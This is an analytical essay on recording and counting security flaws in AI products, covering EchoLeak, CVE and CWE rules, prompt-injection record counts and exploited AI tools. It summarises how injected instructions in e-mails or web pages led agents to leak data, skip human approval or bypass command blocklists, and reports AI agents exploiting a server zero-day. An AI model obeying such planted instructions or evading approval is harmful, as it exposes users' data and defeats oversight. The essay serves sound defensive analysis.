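A taxonomy is only useful if there are records to classify. In conventional software, a record normally appears because a vendor accepts that its product has a vulnerability, and the vulnerability counts as fixed when the vendor releases a corrected version. With AI products, it can be unclear who should accept a report and whether a later change has removed the problem or only made it rarer. "Flaw" here means anything that someone reports, before anybody has decided whether it is a vulnerability.

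### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot uses a company's e-mail, documents and other internal data to answer employees' questions. It searches that data for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the language model's prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Some of the passages may come from a stranger's e-mail.

Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, found that a stranger could use such an e-mail to steal data, and named the vulnerability EchoLeak. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the programmer Simon Willison describes it as a variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Malicious instructions in the prompt make the model look up private data and put it into a web address that leads to the attacker's server. The victim usually has to click the link, but EchoLeak worked without a click.

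Copilot's permission checks didn't prevent this, because Copilot was acting for an employee who was allowed to read the data. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes the researchers' complaint that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to reach privileged data through a language model.

Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025 and Microsoft finalised a patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft is a CNA, so it issued the CVE record itself. It reserved the number CVE-2025-32711 on 9 April and published the record on 11 June, as the copy at GCVE (2025) shows. Aim Labs published its findings the same day. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the vulnerability and customers did not need to do anything.

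Responsibility was fairly simple here because Microsoft built Copilot and ran it on its own servers, so it could accept the report and change the product for everybody. The remedy is harder to judge because the record has only a one-sentence description and no account of what Microsoft changed. If Microsoft closed only the route by which data left the company, Copilot may still follow instructions in strangers' e-mails, and anyone who finds another route will have a new vulnerability with the same cause.

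Microsoft also mapped the record to CWE-74, the broad class for all kinds of injection. CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection, had been in the catalogue for about seven months by then. Microsoft edited its part of the record in February 2026, and the mapping is still CWE-74. A count of CWE-1427 would therefore leave out one of the best-known prompt injections.

### NVIDIA's case against records for models

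Few people would dispute that an application such as Copilot can have a vulnerability, but whether a model can have one is more controversial. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that in most cases it can't. This is a general position, not a response to a particular report, but a vendor that followed it would decline most reports about a model's behaviour.

NVIDIA proposes two tests for a flaw in a model: whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the flaw is specific enough to that model that a CVE number would help users find and correct it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no. For example, any model that answers unrestricted queries is open to copying, so a CVE record for one model would only repeat that the attack exists. The correction should be made in the service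 that allows unlimited queries and returns too much detail. NVIDIA treats leaks of training data and altered images the same way, because in both cases the model is doing what it learned to do, and the surrounding application should control access or detect the malicious queries.

It supports this with a comparison to SQL injection. When a customer can inject commands through a web shop's search box, the vulnerability is in the program that passes the customer's text to the database. People don't blame the database, because it runs whatever commands it receives.

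The comparison is imperfect because the shop's programmer can repair the search box completely. Databases can accept typed text separately from the command, but language models have no equally reliable way to keep instructions and data apart. An application builder can limit what happens after a prompt injection but can't make the model stop following the injected text, and only the model's developer can retrain it.

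NVIDIA allows one exception, for a model whose training data someone has poisoned so that it misbehaves whenever its input contains a hidden trigger. The resulting weights file is a specific compromised file that users could look up and replace. NVIDIA says such a model may warrant a CVE record, although it would often prefer to handle the case by checking where data and models come from.

### Five models and one record

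NVIDIA's second test assumes models of the same kind share the same tendencies. Amazon's record for Kiro Web, the hosted coding environment where crafted text could run commands, suggests they sometimes differ. In CIRCL's copy of the record, the vulnerability depends on which model the agent runs. The five examples, from four developers, are GLM-5, Qwen3-coder-next, DeepSeek v3.2 and two versions of MiniMax.

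Amazon nevertheless took responsibility as the application builder. It attributed the flaw to Kiro Web's failure to clean up content that mixed data with markup, and it corrected the service. Kiro Web is the only affected product in the record, and none of the four developers is listed as a vendor. Correcting the service seems the right choice if the correction is complete, because it should then protect users whichever model they select. Retraining the five models would have left users exposed if they later selected another model with the same behavior.

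Other parties could have prevented either of these attacks too, or at least made them less harmful:

| Party | EchoLeak | Kiro Web |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text more reliably | Train the model not to repeat dangerous text unchanged |
| Application builder | Stop Copilot from sending data to outside addresses | Clean up content before processing it |
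| Tool provider | Refuse requests for private files that result from a stranger's e-mail | Ask the user before running a command |
| Data source | Hold back suspicious e-mail | Remove the planted text |
| Deployer | Let Copilot search fewer documents | Choose a different model |

A CVE record names the affected products, which usually means that one party is held responsible for the flaw. In both cases it was the application builder. If someone had traced the Kiro Web problem to the models instead, each developer could have fixed its own model, and the same discovery might have produced four or five records.

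### How the CVE Program counts AI flaws

The CVE Program has been considering such questions since at least August 2023, when speakers from NVIDIA and Microsoft told its board about the layers of an AI application, according to notes from the CVE Program (2023). These layers include the framework and the code that integrates AI into a product. An AI working group later surveyed its members on which cases should receive a CVE record. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) for 22 January describe the results as "surprisingly mixed".

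On 18 February 2025, the group published its guidance in a blog post, *CVE ID Assignment and CVE Record Publication for AI-Related Vulnerabilities*, and asked other AI groups and CNAs for comments (CVE Program, 2025). The group had planned a series of posts to explain AI terms, present case studies and interpret the existing rules for AI. The board wanted the guidance to develop as more people responded (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 8 January 2025). According to *No CVE No Problem*, a summary by the security vendor Zafran, the group's early conclusions were that a classic security weakness in an AI product can get a record, but that merely getting past a detection mechanism generally doesn't qualify for one.

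By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release AI products, covering problems such as prompt injection and the unsafe loading of model files. It largely shared NVIDIA's view that most problems arise in applications rather than in models, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 1 October. The board was still deciding whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

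The binding text is the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), version 4.2.0, in force since 25 August 2026. It mentions AI only where it forbids CNAs to base a decision about a record solely on the type of technology. No change in the revision history is specific to AI, but one matters for AI products. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), which applied when the guidance appeared, bypassing a detection mechanism could count as a vulnerability if, for example, the vendor had explicitly claimed to detect a certain pattern. The new version excludes bypasses of "inherently imperfect" detection unless, for example, the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has its own vulnerability. A filter that screens prompts for malicious instructions is probably imperfect in this sense, so getting a prompt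 past it would not by itself justify a CVE record, but a resulting leak of private data still could.

The number of records depends mainly on whether a vendor can fix two flaws separately, and on whether products share vulnerable code.

| Situation | CVE records |
|---|---|
| Two flaws that can be fixed separately | Two |
| Two flaws, and the CNA is unsure whether they can be fixed separately | One |
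| Several products that contain the same vulnerable code | One, which they share |
| Several products, and the CNA is unsure whether they share the code | One each |
| Several products that use another product insecurely, although a secure way exists | One each |
| Several products that use another product for which no secure way exists | One |

The last two rows determine how prompt injection is counted. Suppose a dozen applications pass strangers' e-mails to the same language model, and all of them leak data. If the model can be used securely with such text, each application has its own vulnerability and gets its own record; otherwise, the rules require a single record for all twelve. EchoLeak has its own record, which makes sense if Microsoft could have built Copilot securely around the model, but security specialists disagree about how far that is possible. The defaults for uncertain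 cases also conflict, since a CNA should issue one record when it is unsure whether two flaws have separate fixes, but several when it is unsure whether products share code. The rules also don't specify whether a model's weights count as code.

The vendor, as the CNA with the most appropriate scope, usually decides first whether a flaw is a vulnerability. If it decides that it is, other CNAs should accept that. If the flaw is already public and the vendor refuses to issue a record or doesn't answer within 72 hours, an organisation that supervises CNAs must decide whether there is a vulnerability and, if so, direct another CNA to issue the record. If the flaw isn't yet public, the person who reported it can ask a CNA of last resort for a record when the vendor accepts that there is a vulnerability but chooses not to issue one, and has to start a dispute when the vendor denies that there is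 a vulnerability. A vendor that regards model behaviour as harmless therefore can't block a record permanently, but it can make getting one much more work.

### Products without version numbers

A conventional vulnerability record gives a range of affected versions, which customers can compare with the version they have installed. For example, a November 2026 record covers all versions of the monitoring tool REMS up to 1.0.0, in which users could get the chat assistant to reveal its hidden instructions.

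Copilot and Kiro Web run on their vendors' servers, where each new version replaces the previous one for all users. Microsoft entered a hyphen as the affected version of Copilot and added the tag "exclusively-hosted-service", which the rules require when a record covers only fully hosted services. For Kiro Web, Amazon instead entered a date range, 18 May to 30 October 2026.

Dates are more useful for a ranking because they show that Kiro Web was vulnerable for about five and a half months, whereas the hyphen doesn't show when Copilot became vulnerable. The dates still aren't exact, since Amazon describes the service as affected *before* 30 October, but the field for affected versions includes that day. Amazon's record also lacks the tag for hosted services, although Kiro Web appears to be one, so a researcher who searched by the tag would miss the record. The record mentions the models only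 in the description, which a program that counts affected products would not read.

Vendors have some freedom over whether to publish such records. Under the CVE rules, CNAs *should* disclose a vulnerability if it could cause significant harm or if someone besides the vendor has to act or assess the risk. A vendor that has already fixed its own servers may decide that neither applies. Microsoft and Amazon published records of flaws that required no action from customers, but less open companies may fix similar flaws without telling anyone, and those flaws will not appear in any count.

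### Which remedies end a vulnerability

Some AI flaws can be fixed as definitively as a bug in ordinary software. For example, NVIDIA notes that converting a model from an unsafe file format to a safe one removes the risk of hidden code. Flaws that involve a model's learned behaviour are harder to fix.

| Remedy | Example for an e-mail assistant | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Block e-mails that look like instructions to the assistant | Lowers the probability of success |
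| Retraining | Teach the model to ignore such instructions | Lowers the probability of success |
| Narrower permissions | Remove the assistant's ability to contact outside addresses | Ends the vulnerability if the attack needs that ability |
| Server-side update | Install any of these on the vendor's servers | Depends on what is in the update |
| Withdrawal | Stop offering the model | Ends the vulnerability wherever the model is no longer in use |

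A lower probability may not help much against someone who can try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If a filter reduces *p*, the chance that a single e-mail succeeds, from 20 percent to 1 percent, an attacker who sends 300 e-mails still has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which is optimistic because attackers learn from their failures. The filter may still be well worth having, because it slows the attacker down and gives the defender about 297 failed attempts to notice.

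Retraining is also hard to verify, because nobody can inspect the weights and confirm that a tendency has gone. Developers can only test the new model, and a malicious prompt they didn't try may still work. Narrower permissions are easier to check. An assistant that has no means of contacting an outside address can't send data to one, whatever its model does, though it may still give the employee false answers. Removing permissions usually makes the assistant less useful, so vendors don't remove them all.

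A server-side update reaches all users at once, but it may contain a complete repair or only a better filter. Microsoft's patch for EchoLeak could have been either. Withdrawing a model works well when the vendor hosts it and poorly when people have downloaded it, since their copies keep working. The replacement may also have the same tendency as the withdrawn model.

When a fix turns out to be incomplete, the CVE rules let the CNA either issue a new record for the remaining flaw or use the existing one. This complication is occasional in conventional software, but it could arise after every improvement to a model that developers keep retraining and fitting with better filters.

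### Proposals for separate flaw disclosure

Some researchers think AI flaws need their own reporting system. Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, a framework from 2024, builds on the long-standing practice of reporting a vulnerability privately and giving the vendor time to fix it before publication. The framework extends this practice to flaws outside security, such as biased outputs. Developers would document more fully what a model is supposed to do, and the scope could widen as people discover new kinds of flaw. An independent panel would handle disputes between researchers and vendors, and could rule on whether a model's behaviour is a flaw, which the vendor now decides first.

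Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, focus on outside researchers who test general-purpose AI systems. They call for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal protection for researchers acting in good faith, and a shared centre that sends each report to every developer it may concern. The centre would be most useful for a flaw that appears in several companies' models, because a researcher who finds one today may have to contact each company separately.

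Much of the change since then has been within the CVE system. OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* describes how the company reserves a CVE number for a vulnerability, shares the number with the person who reported the flaw, and lists confirmed public records on a disclosure page. In April 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik, who heads the vulnerability-coordination branch at CISA, said that AI companies "should be better represented" in the CVE Program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. In October 2025 the CVE board discussed records that remain permanently in dispute. One suggestion, similar to the independent panel, was to let a group with several perspectives make the final decision. Others preferred to keep both sides' views in the record and let its users judge.

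People who would rather extend the existing system can argue that its rules are already flexible. Under these rules, a CNA that can't reach a clear decision should still issue a record so that others can identify and discuss the problem. The rules also allow for things that become vulnerabilities over time, as when faster computers make an old encryption method insecure. A new way of attacking language models might qualify on the same grounds. MITRE's observation that many AI reports turn out to describe ordinary software weaknesses also supports extending the system.

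The existing CVE system seems sufficient for ranking security weaknesses if its records improve. A CVE vulnerability has to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, which excludes biased or offensive answers, but a security ranking would exclude most of those too. CVE records lack standard fields for the model and its version, and for the other models and products that share a flaw. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, had to build a system of AI agents to sort the records of 2021 to 2025 into flaws unrelated to AI, flaws in the AI supply chain and attacks on the AI itself. Standard fields would make some of that work unnecessary.

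### Effects on a frequency count

Imagine a language model that follows instructions hidden in documents, and 40 products that use it. In 15 of them the worst result is an odd answer. In the other 25 an attacker can steal data or run commands, and ten of those 25 are hosted services. Depending on what the vendors and CNAs decide, the count for prompt injection could be any of these:

| Decision | Records under CWE-1427 |
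|---|---|
| Vendors regard the behaviour as normal for a model and publish nothing | 0 |
| A CNA decides that no secure way of using the model exists | 1 |
| Each of the 25 products gets a record | 25 |
| The same, but the vendors of hosted services correct theirs silently | 15 |
| The same 25, but ten vendors choose CWE-74, as Microsoft did | 15 |
| Each of the 25 gets a second record after its first fix proves incomplete | 50 |

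The products are equally insecure in every row. Labelling mistakes can also add records. On 3 December 2026 IBM published a vulnerability in its operating system IBM i under CWE-1427, although the description mentions no language model and describes an ordinary fault in how the system calls a library. CIRCL lists only 32 records under CWE-1427, so one mislabelled record distorts the count more than it would in a large category.

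The count also does not include how long a flaw lasts, so one record for a model that follows hidden instructions for three years counts no more than one for a search box that the vendor repaired within a week.

MITRE's idea of measuring the share of products with at least one vulnerability of a given type would remove some of this variation. In the example, the share would be 25 out of 40 whether there were 1, 25 or 50 records, as long as a shared record listed every affected product. Silent corrections would still lower the share to 15 out of 40.

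## Vulnerability records: how often each weakness is reported and exploited

Few records are filed under prompt injection (CWE-1427), but the number is growing quickly. GCVE's early listing has six, all published in 2025. GCVE listed 19 on 15 October 2026, and CIRCL's index, which also copies the public CVE List, had 32 by early December, so about two-fifths of the records appeared within roughly seven weeks. The other AI-specific entries have hardly any records or known examples. GCVE has three records for CWE-1426, and MITRE knew of no clear example of CWE-1434 when it added that entry.

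When the numbers are this low, one company can account for most of a year's total. Salesforce published four of the six records from 2025 within 17 minutes of each other on 4 November, for two of its coding tools. The other two records were for GitLab and the code editor Windsurf.

### What the CWE-1427 records describe

The records from 2026 are more varied. GCVE and vuln.today, another public index, together list 16 published between May and November. In nine, an attacker may be able to run code or commands. One of these is for MoviePilot, an open-source media tool whose AI agent reads web pages and torrent descriptions. An attacker can hide instructions there for the agent to run a command and mark it as already confirmed, which bypasses the program's list of forbidden commands. In two records for Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a crafted prompt switches off the step in which a person approves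 what the agent is about to run.

At least one of the 16 records has nothing to do with language models. It describes a Johnson Controls installer that can load an attacker's file in place of the legitimate one. That weakness is CWE-427, so somebody probably typed an extra 1. The mislabelled IBM i record describes a similar fault and may contain the same error.

The two indexes also differ. Vuln.today had 17 records on 23 November, fewer than GCVE had five weeks earlier. Of ten records from May to October in GCVE's index, six are missing from vuln.today's list for the same period. Two of the six list another weakness first, so vuln.today may count a record only under its first weakness. The other four date from 13 to 28 August, which looks like a gap in vuln.today's data. Anyone quoting a count for CWE-1427 should therefore give the index as well as the date.

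### General weaknesses in AI products

Counting ordinary weaknesses in AI products is harder because a CVE record has no field that marks a product as AI. A researcher counting deserialization records for machine-learning software first has to decide which products to include.

The security company Expel started from a list of tools. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story headlines are scarier than reality* gives these totals, among others:

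| Tool | Use | CVE records |
|---|---|---|
| n8n | Automating workflows | 161 |
| Langflow | Assembling language-model applications | 121 |
| OpenClaw | Running a personal AI agent | 102 |
| LangChain | Connecting language models to other programs | 82 |
| Gradio | Building web interfaces for models | 54 |
| Hugging Face | Sharing and running models | 39 |
| LiteLLM | Passing requests to different models | 35 |
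| Ollama | Running models on one's own computer | 30 |

These eight tools have 624 records in total. CWE-1427 has 32 across all products, and Langflow alone has almost four times that number. Even if all 32 were for these eight tools, they would make up only 5 percent of the total, so most of the tools' reported vulnerabilities must have other labels. Some may still involve prompt injection, as in the LangChain case that fits both CWE-1427 and server-side request forgery.

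### A study of 1,359 vulnerabilities

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks*, read the reports themselves instead of depending on the labels. They did this for applications that use "System One" models, which return a typed answer with a probability instead of free text. A program might ask one whether a message is spam or whether a command is safe to run. TypeSafe AI released the first such model, Jev, on 15 September 2026.

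By 26 November the researchers had found 523 applications on GitHub that called one of these models. They searched GitHub's security advisories and each project's issue reports for words such as "vulnerability". They kept reports that gave evidence of a concrete weakness in model-related code already in the project, which left 1,359 vulnerabilities. They also searched the CVE database but found no records, possibly because the applications were so new. A Top 25 based on CVE records therefore could not have ranked the weaknesses in this kind of software.

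They mapped the vulnerabilities to the most specific CWE entries that fitted, 135 in all. They then regrouped the vulnerabilities into 17 types, because the entries were too uneven to serve as classes. Some entries combined different failings. CWE-863, incorrect authorization, covered both a program that skipped a required check by the model and one that let the model's verdict replace a person's approval. Other entries divided a single failing, such as not validating the model's response. A program that doesn't check the response's type falls under CWE-1287, while one that doesn't check whether the probabilities add up to one falls under CWE-1288.

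Five types account for 62 percent of the vulnerabilities. The most common is unintentionally sending sensitive data to a model provider (202 cases). The others are exposure of private data in logs and other outputs (174), incomplete enforcement of the application's own rules (172), poor authentication of users and services (152), and missing limits on resources (147).

Only 35 cases are of the type closest to prompt injection, in which an application treats untrusted content as instructions or evidence. Path and file-system errors account for 29 cases, unsafe execution and display of output for 27, and unsafe deserialization of model files for three.

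These proportions may not apply to other AI products. A System One model chooses between answers the developer defined, while an agent with a shell can do far more when it follows a stranger's instructions. The method probably also favours flaws that are visible in code, because a reader can spot a password in a log file but usually has to try a prompt injection to learn whether it works.

### Danger scores from real numbers

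Placing prompt injection on the scale of an earlier Top 25 shows roughly where it would rank. The calculation below uses Galhardo and colleagues' 2019 counts and averages for cross-site scripting and deserialization. It assumes that the rarest weakness had one record and that CVSS scores ran from 0 to 10. The average for CWE-1427 comes from the 13 records in GCVE's two listings that have a version 3.1 score.

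| Weakness | Records | Average CVSS | Danger score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting, 2019 | 1,571 | 5.83 | 58 |
| Deserialization of untrusted data, 2019 | 83 | 9.01 | 4.7 |
| Prompt injection (CWE-1427), 2025 and 2026 | 32 | 6.9 | 1.4 |
| Improper validation of generative AI output (CWE-1426) | 3 | unknown | at most 0.13 |

The comparison favors the AI weaknesses because it compares all their records to date with those from a single year, when far fewer CVE records were published than today. Even so, prompt injection scores well below 2.54, the score that ranked 25th in 2025.

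The score is a poor measure of how dangerous prompt injection is. At the same average severity, prompt injection would score as high as deserialization with 108 records, a total it would reach if about 70 percent of its cases are now missing or carry another label. That is quite possible, because Microsoft filed EchoLeak under CWE-74 and vendors can fix hosted services without publishing anything. The average severity is also unstable, at 6.0 for the 2025 records and 7.5 for the eight scored records from 2026.

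The data from Li and colleagues allow a different calculation, with more cases but a cruder measure of severity. They did not calculate CVSS scores, because the reports seldom described the conditions for an attack well enough. They rated only the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, low or high, and 276 vulnerabilities had a high rating in at least one of these. The share of such vulnerabilities can stand in for the severity term:

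| Type | Cases | High impact | Frequency term | Severity term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing resource limits | 147 | 70 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 34 |
| Incomplete policy enforcement | 172 | 44 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 22 |
| Poor service authentication | 152 | 38 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 19 |
| Sensitive data sent unintentionally | 202 | at most 7 | 1.00 | at most 0.03 | at most 3.5 |
| Private data exposed | 174 | at most 7 | 0.86 | at most 0.04 | at most 3.5 |

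The last two types are the most common, but they have only seven high-impact cases between them and score far below the other three. The same formula orders MITRE's data largely by frequency, but severity decides the order here because the five counts differ by a factor of less than 1.5, while the shares of high-impact cases differ by a factor of more than ten. The result also depends on treating a high availability rating as equal to a high confidentiality rating, and a hospital and a games company might weigh these differently.

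### Who reports, and how often

All 16 of the 2026 records from GCVE and vuln.today give version numbers, so they concern software that people can install or update. Kiro Web is a rare exception among the CWE-1427 records. A CVE-based count will mostly leave out the most widely used chatbots, however often prompt injection succeeds against them, because they run on their developers' servers.

Among products with records, those from careful vendors look worst. GitLab's 2025 record for CWE-1427 came from its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reports, and one of its own employees found the vulnerability behind its 2026 record. A company that neither pays for reports nor looks for flaws may have just as many vulnerabilities and no records. A single researcher can also raise the count. Piotr Ryciak found both vulnerabilities in the programming tool Eclipse Theia, and the Eclipse Foundation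 published the two records within five minutes of each other.

Some CVE records don't represent a separate vulnerability. In *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?*, Jericho compares the 48,175 CVE records published in 2025 with the 44,146 vulnerabilities that the commercial database VulnDB tracked in the same period, and concludes that at least 4,000 records were not distinct vulnerabilities. Some researchers "farm" records by requesting a new one for each slightly altered copy of the same hobby program. The Linux kernel team, the third-largest source of records that year, also issues them for ordinary bugs, reasoning that any bug might affect security. AI software seems open to the same overcounting, because developers often copy example code from one project to another.

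### Disagreement over the cause

People who agree that a vulnerability exists may still disagree about how to classify the underlying weakness. NIST's *CWE Statistics for VulnCheck* (2026) compares the labels that VulnCheck, a security company and busy CNA, gave to 40 records with the labels NIST's analysts chose. VulnCheck issued the CWE-1427 records for MoviePilot and Context7, a service that supplies documentation to coding agents.

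As of 10 July 2026, 25 of VulnCheck's 42 mappings (59.5 percent) matched NIST's. NIST is lenient about what it accepts as a match, and only 17 of the 25 were identical. In the other eight, VulnCheck had chosen a more specific entry than NIST, such as stack-based buffer overflow where NIST had out-of-bounds write.

The disagreements change the counts. Of the 40 records, VulnCheck assigned one each to path traversal, SQL injection and server-side request forgery, while NIST assigned four, four and three. The sample is small and includes many products unrelated to AI, so the match rate for AI records could be higher or lower. But if specialists disagree this often about long-established weaknesses, they are unlikely to agree more often about one added to the catalogue in 2024.

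Records that list more than one weakness add to the uncertainty. Three of the ten records from May to October in GCVE's index do this. One is for MCP Calculate Server, which lets AI agents do mathematics. It passed expressions to a Python function that runs any code it receives. The record lists both code injection and prompt injection, although its description mentions only the unsafe function. Replacing that function would fix the vulnerability without changing any prompts.

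### The end of full analysis at the NVD

For years, NIST's analysts tried to examine every CVE record, which provided a second opinion on such labels. NIST gave up that goal on 15 April 2026 (NIST, 2026). Submissions grew by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 they were almost a third higher than a year earlier. NIST analysed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 percent more than in any previous year, but still fell behind. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," the NIST computer scientist Harold Booth said at a conference on 15 April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

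NIST now gives priority to vulnerabilities listed in the KEV catalog, those in software that the federal government uses, and those in software that counts as critical under a 2021 executive order (SiliconANGLE, *NIST shifts National Vulnerability Database to risk-based triage*, 2026). All other records still appear in the NVD, but NIST has set no date for analysing them. NIST also moved its backlog of records from before March 2026 into an unscheduled category. Anyone can e-mail NIST to ask it to analyse a particular record.

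A popular AI library may qualify because a federal agency uses it. A small agent tool such as LangAlpha or Vibe-Trading, both of which have CWE-1427 records, probably will not. All 16 of the 2026 records appeared after the change, so many may only ever have the CNA's label. NIST staff are then unlikely to notice that an installer fault is filed under CWE-1427, the number for prompt injection.

The change also affects severity scores, because NIST no longer routinely adds its own when the CNA has provided one. The Eclipse Foundation scored its two Theia records only under CVSS version 4.0, which the Top 25 formula doesn't accept. Unless somebody adds a version 3 score or MITRE changes its formula, both records will drop out of the calculation. CISA supplies some missing scores, including those for all four Salesforce records from 2025, which Salesforce hadn't scored.

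MITRE can still ask CNAs to review their mappings, as it did for the 2025 list. But because NIST analyses fewer records, the ranking depends more on how well each vendor knows the catalogue, and developers of new AI tools often have little experience with it.

### AI products in the KEV catalog

Frequency shows what people report, and the KEV catalog shows what attackers have used. CISA had added 324 vulnerabilities in 2026 by 27 November, against 224 in the same period of 2025, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). At least five of the 324 are in products made for AI or data-science work. Four of them are:

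| Product | Vulnerability | What an attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-42271, command injection | Run commands on the server from any user account |
| Marimo, a notebook for Python code | CVE-2026-39987 | Run code without logging in |
| Langflow | CVE-2026-9198, code injection | Run code without logging in |
| MONAI Label, a tool for annotating medical images | CVE-2026-133968, path traversal | Write files anywhere on the server and so run code |

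HEAL Security's *LiteLLM Flaw CVE-2026-42271 Exploited in the Wild, Chains to Unauthenticated RCE* dates the LiteLLM entry to June. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities to KEV* (2026) covers the Langflow entry, from early August. CISA added the fifth, another LiteLLM vulnerability, on 2 September. According to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026), the same batch included flaws in Kestra, which automates workflows, and Starlette, a Python web framework. AI services often use such software, but so do many other services, so the total is five or seven depending on whether these two count as AI products.

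Security Unlocked's *The advisory is the starting gun* reports that attackers began exploiting the Marimo vulnerability within ten hours of the public advisory. Attackers exploited a vulnerability in MONAI Label before there was an advisory. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) reports that AI agents used this previously unknown vulnerability to take full control of a server. Trent's *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (2026) adds that the attackers had links to China, and that many installations of MONAI Label don't require users to log in by default.

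None of the attacks in the table requires misleading a model. Where the weakness behind an attack is known, it is an ordinary one that MITRE's catalogue has covered for years. This supports Lai and Spring's view that AI systems need the same basic security as other software, at least for the servers and tools around a model.

None of the 17 records that Vuln.today listed under CWE-1427 (prompt injection) was in the KEV catalog on 23 November, but this is weak evidence that attackers ignore prompt injection. In MITRE's 2025 data, about 0.47 percent of all CVE records were also in the catalog. At that rate, 17 records would produce an average of 0.08 entries. Even if prompt-injection records were ten times as likely as others to be in the catalog, there would be a 44 percent chance that none of the 17 appeared. The catalog is also meant to guide patching, and organisations have nothing to patch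 when the vulnerable product is a hosted assistant.

### Predictions and labels

Two other sources cover vulnerabilities that aren't in the catalog. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, or *EPSS*, estimates the probability that somebody will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. For the ten most recent CWE-1427 records in vuln.today, the estimates run from 0.04 percent for nnU-Net, a tool for analysing medical images, to 1 percent for MoviePilot. If the estimates are accurate, the chance that anyone will exploit any of the ten within 30 days is at most their sum, about 4 percent.

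EPSS scores for prompt-injection vulnerabilities may well be too low. EPSS is trained on exploitation that defenders have observed, and defenders recognise an attack on a web server more easily than an instruction in an e-mail that an AI assistant followed. It has also been trained on few prompt-injection records.

CISA labels many CVE records by exploitation status, as "none", "poc" (a public demonstration, or *proof of concept*, exists) or "active". Of the 16 records in GCVE's two listings, 15 have a label. Thirteen are marked "none", two (for Windsurf and nnU-Net) are marked "poc", and no record is marked "active". CISA also judged that attackers could automate the exploitation of five of the 15.

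The label "none" calls for some caution because CISA often assigns it very early. It labelled one of the Amazon Strands records 14 minutes after publication, which left hardly any time for anyone to try an attack. The record for Context7 is also marked "none", although VulnCheck had linked it to a researcher's article tagged as containing an exploit. These labels would be more useful for a ranking if CISA revisited them after six months or a year.

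### From counts to rates

Suppose that 600 products pass outside text to a language model and 30 of them have a reported prompt injection, while 40 products load model files from strangers and ten of them have a reported case of unsafe loading. Prompt injection has three times as many reports, but it affects only 5 percent of the products exposed to it, compared with 25 percent for unsafe loading. A developer who compared only the counts would underestimate the risk of loading such files.

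The missing number is the *exposure*, meaning the number of systems, users or interactions in which the weakness could be exploited. With *N* for the number of cases and *E* for the exposure, the rate for weakness *X* is

$$Rate(X) = \frac{N_X}{E_X}$$

CVE records provide only *N*, so they can't explain why CWE-1427 grew from six records in 2025 to 32 in total. Developers may have become more careless, there may be many more agents, or CNAs may have learned to use the label.

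Li and colleagues come closer to a rate because they started from a set of applications. Their 35 cases of untrusted content treated as instructions or evidence can affect at most 35 of the 523 applications, or 6.7 percent. For sensitive data sent unintentionally, the upper limit is 39 percent. The true shares are lower if some applications have several vulnerabilities of the same type. The right denominator still differs between weaknesses. For example, an application that only calls a provider's model over the internet never loads a model file. If only 20 of the 523 applications load one, the three cases of unsafe deserialization could affect up to 15 percent of those 20.

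Several denominators are within reach, though each leaves something out:

| Denominator | Possible source | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Products with the relevant feature | Searches of public code | Leaves out private code and hosted services |
| Installations | Download statistics, scans for servers open to the internet | Automated downloads inflate the figure, and scans miss internal servers |
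| Users | Vendors' own figures | Vendors seldom say how many people use a particular feature |
| Tasks that an agent carries out | Vendors' logs | The logs are private, and companies define a task differently |

The number of products with the relevant feature is probably the best denominator for a list that tells developers which mistakes to avoid, and researchers can estimate that number without a vendor's help. Someone deciding what to patch needs to know about installations and how they are configured. OpenHuman, a desktop assistant, has a vulnerability that lets a stranger's e-mail trigger actions in the background, but it affects only people who have connected an account such as Gmail or Slack. GitLab's 2026 vulnerability matters only where people use the AI agent feature. Counting every copy of either product would understate the rate for the people at risk.

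## Expert votes and incident records: the OWASP ranking of 2026

Vulnerability records leave out most hosted services, and they can't show what worries the people who defend AI systems. OWASP asks those people to vote. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications dates from 2023, and the first two editions relied on practitioners' judgement alone. For the third, published in early August 2026, OWASP (2026) also counted records of actual incidents.

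### How OWASP combined votes and records

The project collected 7,714 "incidents" from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. It then used classifiers, which are programs that sort texts into categories, to identify the 6,639 with enough detail to sort. The other 1,075, or 14 percent, were excluded. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, described the process in an article by the security company ReversingLabs.

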